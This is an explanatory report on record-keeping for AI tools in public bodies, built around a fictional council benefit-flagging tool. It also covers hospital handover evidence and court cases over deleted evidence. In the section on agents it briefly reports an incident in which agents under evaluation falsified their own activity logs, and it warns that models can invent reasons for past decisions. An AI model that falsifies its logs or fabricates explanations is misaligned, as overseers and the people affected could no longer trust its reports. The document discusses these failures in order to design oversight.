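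Later work has looked at which reasons are worth writing down. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues start from the view that full documentation takes too much effort to write, maintain and read. According to *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025), two controlled experiments found that the value of a piece of information depends on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on what the reader is trying to do. For example, a successor deciding whether to widen the repairs tool's use needs the assumption that staff read every request, while a lawyer asking who approved it needs the signature and the date.

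The format of the documentation seems to matter much less. In *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture*, Ernst and Robillard (2023) gave 65 participants either narrative essays or structured documents about a software system, then asked them questions about its design. Format had no significant association with the quality of their answers, and the dominant factor was whether they had seen the source code before. This doesn't contradict the Rome experiment, because every participant had documentation. It suggests that a department should spend less time choosing a template and more time letting the new risk owner work with the tool.

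In all these experiments, participants received the right document at the start. None of them had to find it after an office move or establish what a manager knew on a particular date. The results support recording the reasons behind decisions for successors, but they do not show how useful the same files would be to a court.

### Structured handover in hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, which gives researchers far more handovers to study than a government department would produce in decades. The best-known programme is I-PASS, whose letters stand for the five parts of a handover:

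- Illness severity: how worried the next doctor should be.
- Patient summary: what has happened and the plan for treatment.
- Action list: what needs doing, by when and by whom.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and how to respond.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of 10,740 admissions to nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after the hospitals adopted the I-PASS handover programme. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

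The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so another change at the same time could explain part of the improvement. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers were responsible and the patients were about equally ill. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so the results don't show what the five headings would do alone.

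Later studies mostly found benefits too, but with weaker measurements or smaller effects. In a 2023 study of 32 hospitals, reports of harm related to handovers fell by almost half, but the reports came from the doctors themselves. A randomised trial published in 2018 introduced a version of I-PASS to eight intensive care units at different times. Clinicians less often felt unprepared because of a poor handover, but the trial found no change in how long patients stayed.

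This is the strongest evidence that changing how people hand over work can prevent harm. It applies best to a planned handover between two risk owners who can meet. The last two parts of I-PASS would be especially useful for an AI system. A departing head of housing could say what might go wrong ("if staff stop reading requests, tenants with poor English will wait longer"), and the successor would have to repeat it in their own words. If the successor said "so the tool handles language problems", the departing head would still be there to correct the misunderstanding. NIST's rule on new authorising officials requires a review and a signature, but not a conversation between the two people.

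Hospital handover is much less useful as a model for answering the questions people ask years later. It has to preserve information for about twelve hours, and the patient is there to be examined if the notes are wrong. It concerns what to do next more than why a colleague chose a treatment last year. Doctors also practise handovers every day, while a department might hand over an AI system once in three years, between people who have never done it before. If the post stays empty for four months, as often happens after a reorganisation, nobody is there to receive the handover.

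### AI tools for searching old files

Many organisations now hope that AI will make careful filing less necessary, since a language model could read the whole archive and answer a successor's question even if the pilot results were in a badly named spreadsheet. A common reply is that such tools improve retrieval but cannot supply a reason nobody recorded.

The first half of that reply is very plausible, but recent research gives it little direct support. In *Beyond Implementation*, Treacy, Looney and colleagues (2026) surveyed 75 people at a global technology company and held focus groups with 23 about AI tools for documenting knowledge. They found that lasting use depended as much on the company's culture and employees' engagement as on what the tools could do. This is useful to a manager about to buy such a tool, but it doesn't show whether the tools helped anybody find the right document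 faster or more often.

The evidence is better that AI can search on a scale people can't. Claude, for example, reviewed 9.2 million of Anthropic's old test transcripts. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident because staff had left out the relevant transcripts, and a council's search tool would likewise miss records on a supplier's platform or in a former employee's mailbox if nobody connected it to them. The tool would also need permission to read legal advice and staff emails, which many organisations will be reluctant to give.

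The second half of the reply is right if "recorded" includes the traces of their reasons that people leave in emails, meeting transcripts and change tickets without writing a decision record. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* describes a tool, DRMiner, that extracts reasons from developers' discussions, and a separate analysis of 156 emails that found nine types of reason. *GADR* concerns drafting decision records from meeting transcripts. Software like this could recover an engineer's ten-minute description of a fault when the official minutes read "no concerns raised".

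AI could even help explain the "adj." column. Given the spreadsheet and the original requests, a model could detect that most of the adjusted rows were requests in poor English and suggest that staff had moved them up by hand. An auditor could check this against the logs, but no analysis of the spreadsheet could show whether the head of housing had heard about the problem before signing.

Where a decision has left no traces, a model may offer a convincing guess at the reason for it. A model asked why the city bought the repairs tool could easily answer that the city wanted to reduce waiting times, because that is why most cities would buy one. The real reason might have been a grant that was about to expire. If someone pastes the model's answer into the file, a reader in 2035 may take it for the department's own explanation. Software architects seem alert to this risk. In *What Will Remain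 Human in Software Architecture?*, participants reported using AI to generate decision records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind them.

An organisation could test its own tool before relying on it by asking it to explain twenty old decisions, with links to its sources. The set would include ten with the reasons on file and ten for which a thorough search by people had found none. The first ten would show how well the tool retrieves reasons, and the others would show how often it finds something people had missed, reports that it can't tell, or makes up an answer.

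AI can probably do more good before people leave than afterwards. It could transcribe the meeting at which the head of housing approves the tool, draft a decision record the same day, and prompt attendees to add which options they rejected and who accepted the risk. The people who know would still be there to correct the draft. Some of them may speak less freely if they know they are being transcribed. A manager who wants no record can also turn the software off, much as somebody at the Post Office apparently tried to keep its weekly calls off the record.

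## A minimum set of records, applied to one deployment

Someone has to decide what the file should contain before software can draft a record on the day of a meeting. The seven records proposed below each respond to a failure in the earlier cases. They do not include logs, which an organisation still needs to find out what a system did to a particular person.

| Record | What it contains | Who keeps it | How long | Failure it prevents |
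|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Decision, date, reasons, rejected options, objections, known limitations, conditions, decider's name | Central records team | Life of the tool plus six years | Investigators have to infer the reasons from emails, as with Robodebt |
| List of known limitations | Each fault, who found it and when, whom it affects, what staff did | Risk owner writes it, records team stores it | The same, with no entries deleted | Nobody can tell when the organisation learned of a fault |
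| Risk acceptance | Remaining risk in numbers, signatory's name and authority, expiry date | Records team, with a copy for internal audit | The same, including expired ones | The register names only today's owner |
| Frozen test evidence | Inputs, outputs, exact model version, settings, instructions | IT team, with a digital fingerprint held by audit | The same, without personal data | Nobody can check the figures after the model's retirement |
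| Supplier file | Contract, dated statements of limits, fault lists, retirement notices | Contract manager | The same, even if the contract ends sooner | The supplier knows of faults that the customer never reads about, as at the Post Office |
| Change history | Date, old and new version, reason, approver | A system that staff can add to but not edit | The same | Readers apply the launch file to a later version |
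| Register entry | Past and present names of the tool, past and present owners, location of the other six records | Information governance lead | Permanently | The records exist but nobody can find them |

The team that uses the tool shouldn't hold the only copy of any record, because a reorganisation may break up the team. Six years is a placeholder for the local time limit on legal claims. The period starts when the tool goes out of use, so it can't run out while people still rely on the tool.

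The timing of the decision record also matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI laboratories, which staff would complete before anyone acts on the decision. If somebody adds an objection afterwards, the record shows that the organisation heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision.

### A council adopts a flagging tool

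Suppose that in 2026 a council wants software to choose which benefit claims its officers check before payment. The tool sends each claim to a language model on another company's servers, and the model decides whether to flag it. (The people and figures here are fictional.) In July the council tries the tool on 4,000 old claims that officers had found to be valid:

| Claimant's pay | Valid claims tested | Wrong flags | Rate | Valid claims a year | Predicted wrong flags a year |
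|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 5,000 | 450 |
| Regular | 3,000 | 70 | 2.3% | 15,000 | 350 |
| All | 4,000 | 160 | 4% | 20,000 | 800 |

The tool is nearly four times as likely to flag a valid claim if the claimant's pay is irregular. A file that gave only the 4% average would be accurate but omit this difference. The test was also fairly small, so the true figure for irregular pay could plausibly be between 360 and 540 a year.

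The head of benefits, Ruth Ellery, decides to go ahead and completes this decision record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 October 2026, officers will check only the new claims that the tool flags |
| Date and decider | 14 September 2026, Ruth Ellery, head of benefits, under delegated powers |
| Reason | Officers now check every claim, and the average wait for a first payment is 31 days. We expect the tool to cut this to 12 |
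| Options rejected | Two more officers: £90,000 a year, no budget. Random checks: would miss most overpayments. Tool for regular pay only: average wait would fall only to 17 days |
| Evidence | Test of July 2026 on 4,000 old claims, file 26/118 |
| Known limitations | About 800 wrong flags a year among 20,000 valid claims. About 450 of these (360 to 540) will affect the 5,000 claimants with irregular pay. We have not tested claims from self-employed people |
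| Objection | Karen Blythe, senior benefits officer: people with irregular pay can least afford a delay. I have kept them in because officers will check flags quickly |
| Conditions | Officers check each flagged claim within five working days. Nobody refuses a claim because of a flag alone |
| Reopen the decision if | A condition changes, the model changes, or wrong flags pass 1,000 a year |
| How to reverse it | Officers can go back to checking every claim within two weeks |

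The record fits on a page or two. Ellery signs a separate risk acceptance the same day. It expires after a year or when she leaves the post, whichever comes first.

The file then grows as things change:

- March 2027: officers notice that the tool treats two payslips in one week as evidence of two jobs. Blythe adds this to the list of known limitations.
- May 2027: Ellery leaves. Her successor, Daniel Osei, reviews the file and signs a new risk acceptance.
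- November 2027: three officers' posts are vacant, so Osei extends the deadline for checks from 5 to 20 working days. This changes a condition, so he writes a second, shorter decision record and accepts the risk of longer delays.
- January 2028: the supplier rewrites the instructions that the tool sends to the model. The council reruns its saved test claims and finds little difference.
- April 2028: benefits merges into a customer services department, whose head takes over the risk and signs for it.
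- December 2028: the model's developer retires it. The council tests the replacement on the saved claims and records a new decision.

In June 2029, after Ellery and Osei have both left, a care worker with changing shifts complains to the council. The tool flagged her claim in February 2028, she waited seven weeks for her money, and she fell behind with her rent. She wants to know why the council used the tool, whether it knew the tool was worse for people like her, and who decided that this was acceptable.

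### Answering the complaint from the records

A complaints officer finds the tool in the register, follows the links to the other records and writes three answers:

- The council used the tool to cut the average wait for a first payment from 31 days to 12. It considered leaving out people with irregular pay, but rejected this because the average would then have fallen only to 17 days.
- It expected the tool to flag about 9 in every 100 valid claims from people with irregular pay, against 2 or 3 in every 100 from others. Since March 2027 it had also known about the problem with two payslips in one week.
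- Osei accepted the risk as it stood in February 2028. Ellery had accepted a delay of up to 5 working days, and he had accepted one of up to 20. The care worker waited 35, a delay that nobody had accepted.

The last answer would be easy to get wrong, because the launch file contains only Ellery's name. The officer still needs the care worker's own case file to find out whether the flag was a mistake and why the check took so long. An ombudsman might read all this and conclude that Blythe was right in 2026.

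The officer would have had more trouble with any one of the records missing:

| Missing record | What the officer could still establish | What the council would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records | The test results and who accepted the risk | Why the council wanted the tool, and that it considered leaving out people with irregular pay |
| List of known limitations | The 450 wrong flags predicted at launch | The payslip fault that officers found later |
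| Risk acceptances | That Osei chose the longer deadline | Signed proof that he knew how many people it could affect |
| Frozen test evidence | The predicted figures | Any way to check them, since the model has gone |
| Supplier file | What the council's own staff knew | Whether the supplier had warned the council about irregular pay |
| Change history | How the tool performed in July 2026 | Whether those results still applied to the version that flagged her claim |
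| Register entry | Very little at first | Weeks of searching under the name of a department that no longer exists |

The records overlap on purpose, so if one is lost, the others can usually supply part of the answer. The exception in this case is the reasons for decisions, which only the decision records contain. Somebody could rebuild the register by searching and get some of the supplier's warnings from the supplier, but if the decision records were lost, by 2029 the council would have to find Ellery and hope that she remembered the reasons.

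### A rehearsal

People who know a tool well may not notice gaps in its file, because they fill them from memory. The council could find the gaps with a rehearsal, which is also a proposal:

1. An internal auditor picks a tool and a date some time after its launch, without warning the team. The later date catches anyone who reads only the launch file.
2. A member of staff who had no part in the deployment gets the tool's name, the date and half a working day. They can search the council's systems but can't ask anyone for help.
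3. They answer the three questions and cite a dated document for each answer.
4. The auditor goes through the answers with the risk owner and marks each one as right, wrong or missing.
5. The risk owner adds whatever would have prevented the mistakes, and the auditor files the result with the time taken.

Suppose a colleague from the parking department tries this in November 2026 and takes "450 wrong flags" to mean that the council will wrongly refuse 450 people. Ellery can then add a sentence explaining that a flag delays a payment until an officer has checked the claim, since the complaints officer in 2029 would have nobody to ask.

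A rehearsal is most useful about a month after launch, before a merger and before a model is retired, while people can still correct the file. Doing one every year for every tool would be excessive.

The evidence for rehearsals is indirect. Information requests, lawsuits and audits have served as unplanned rehearsals and revealed many gaps. In the hospital handover programme, the incoming doctor had to repeat the main points back, but the hospitals made several other changes at the same time. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the authority to stop an AI system, which they call "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. None of this shows that a rehearsed file will be easier to use five years later. A council with twenty tools could test this by rehearsing the files for ten of them, chosen at random, and two years later asking newcomers about all twenty.

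### Agents that outlast the person who set them up

Suppose the council also sets up a software agent in 2027. Every night it looks for newly flagged claims and emails the claimants to ask for payslips. The officer who wrote its instructions then moves to another job. After the merger, claimants have to upload payslips with their claims, but the agent keeps asking for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the problem as an agent storing an instruction without the purpose behind it.

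They propose that every agent should have a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The council's register could therefore include:

- Owner: Karen Blythe
- Purpose: to collect the payslips officers need for checking flagged claims
- Permissions: read flags and contact details, send one standard email
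- Expiry date: 30 April 2028

Whoever renewed the agent that April would have to read the purpose, and would probably notice that the merged department already had the payslips. The council should also send the reminder to the owner's manager, in case the owner has left. The reminder should go out a few weeks early, because stopping an agent can harm claimants who still depend on its emails.

A separate monitoring system should log what an agent does. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs. They also cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

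### Cost, box-ticking and privacy

The seven records take time that officers could spend on claims. Suppose keeping them for the flagging tool takes five working days a year. If an officer needs half an hour to clear each wrong flag, 800 wrong flags take 400 hours, or more than fifty working days. The records would then save about as much time as they take if they helped the council to prevent a tenth of the wrong flags. These numbers are guesses, but a council can easily replace them with its own.

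Keeping all seven records is harder to justify across a whole organisation. English hospital trusts have about one clinical safety officer for every 80 digital tools, and no officer could keep seven good records for each. It makes more sense to keep the full set only for tools that can seriously affect someone's money, health, home or freedom. A tool that summarises minutes needs only a register entry and a paragraph on why the council bought it.

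Some staff will resist the work, and others will write "improved efficiency" in every box. Empty answers are harder to write when the form asks for a number, a rejected option or a colleague's objection, although a dishonest manager could still invent a convincing objection and reply. A rehearsal would expose answers that a newcomer can't use. The records also need consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". For example, when a risk acceptance for the flagging tool expires, officers should go back to checking every claim until somebody signs a new one.

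Privacy is a good reason to delete some of the evidence, because old claims contain people's wages, addresses and family circumstances. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a much more detailed record of every AI-assisted decision, and warns that such records could leak confidential data. Most of the minimum set avoids this problem because it describes the tool, not the claimants.

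The test evidence needs more care. The council could keep only the totals from its 4,000 real claims, then run the tool on 200 made-up claims with different patterns of pay and save every answer. It can keep the made-up claims indefinitely, because they describe nobody, and rerun them in 2028. The saved answers would show how the old model treated a particular pattern of pay, but not how often it was wrong about real people.

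The decision record also names staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the name of the person who made a decision, but letting only an independent supervisor see who objected, so that junior staff can speak up without being punished. The council could leave Blythe's name out of any published version.

### Records that could be used in court

A council lawyer might object that Ellery's record is a legal risk, because it proves that the council expected about 450 wrong flags a year among people with irregular pay and deployed the tool anyway. If the council had never tested the tool, the care worker's solicitor would have no such document to show a judge.

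Google's competition cases in the United States suggest that this fear is realistic, but also that avoiding records is risky. From 2008, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless they changed a setting, and continued to do so after receiving notice to preserve evidence. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, it also told staff to add a lawyer to emails about sensitive issues and to avoid terms such as "market share". In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist. He criticised these practices, remarking that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". However, he imposed no sanctions, because he could decide the case without assuming that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google.

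Google fared worse in a California case brought by the games company Epic, where a judge ruled that Google had "willfully" failed to preserve relevant chats, PYMNTS reported. *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes Judge James Donato's remedy, which was to tell the jury it could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable to Google. The jury found against Google in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails*. Google has contested similar accusations in a separate case about advertising technology. It argued that the plaintiffs had not shown it hid evidence, given the "mountains" of electronic material it had supplied, according to Sawicki (2025) in *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*.

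Google lost both of the first two cases despite deleting chats. But Mehta's remark suggests that the training had some effect, and the missing messages might have changed the result in a weaker case against Google.

The allegations about Meta are closer to the council's situation because they concern a company's research into whether its own products harmed people, though the products were social media and virtual reality. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) described his six years as a Meta researcher to a US Senate subcommittee. He alleged that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage, and that Meta softened or erased findings. He also alleged that Meta had recordings and notes destroyed, leaving researchers' memories as the only real evidence of some problems. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta denied the allegations and called the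 claims at the heart of the hearing "nonsense".

Two American courts have since disagreed about four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023, in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. Legal advice is normally privileged, meaning a company's opponents can't see it, but it loses that protection if the client uses it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct.

In October 2025, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice in this way. The lawyers had told researchers to "remove" and "block" research while Meta was facing related lawsuits. The judge did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were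 deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In July 2026 an appeals court declined to overturn the order, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports.

Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, applied a different legal test and let Meta keep the messages privileged (*Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, Daily Journal, 2026). Berman explains that Kang based this largely on Meta having kept the versions of its research from before and after the lawyers' advice (*An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, 2026). Because anyone could compare the versions, he found that Meta had destroyed no evidence. He ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions and warned that his ruling would lose its basis if they did not exist.

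The council's lawyer should therefore welcome a change history. If the lawyer suggests more careful wording for Ellery's record, the history will still contain the original, which makes it much harder to accuse the council of destroying evidence.

A company can also keep its reasons private without deleting them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, one judge ordered the company to produce communications about why it had deleted two datasets of books. In February 2026 another judge set that order aside, according to JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic*. The communications may be properly privileged, but outsiders still can't read the reasons. A council can avoid this problem by putting its practical reasons in the decision record and its legal advice in a separate file.

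An honest record can also help in court. Ellery's record shows that she had the tool tested, answered an objection and set a five-day limit to reduce the harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that reviewers should judge whether a decision was reasonable, not how it turned out. Under that standard, a good record would protect the person who made the decision. Courts will not always apply it, and a council could lose a case because it wrote down what it knew.

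Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of staying silent by letting courts infer that a legally required record was unfavourable when an organisation can't produce it, much as Donato let the jury do with Google's chats. They would first have to require organisations to write the record, because a duty to preserve messages, which Google failed to do, doesn't cover reasons that were never written down.
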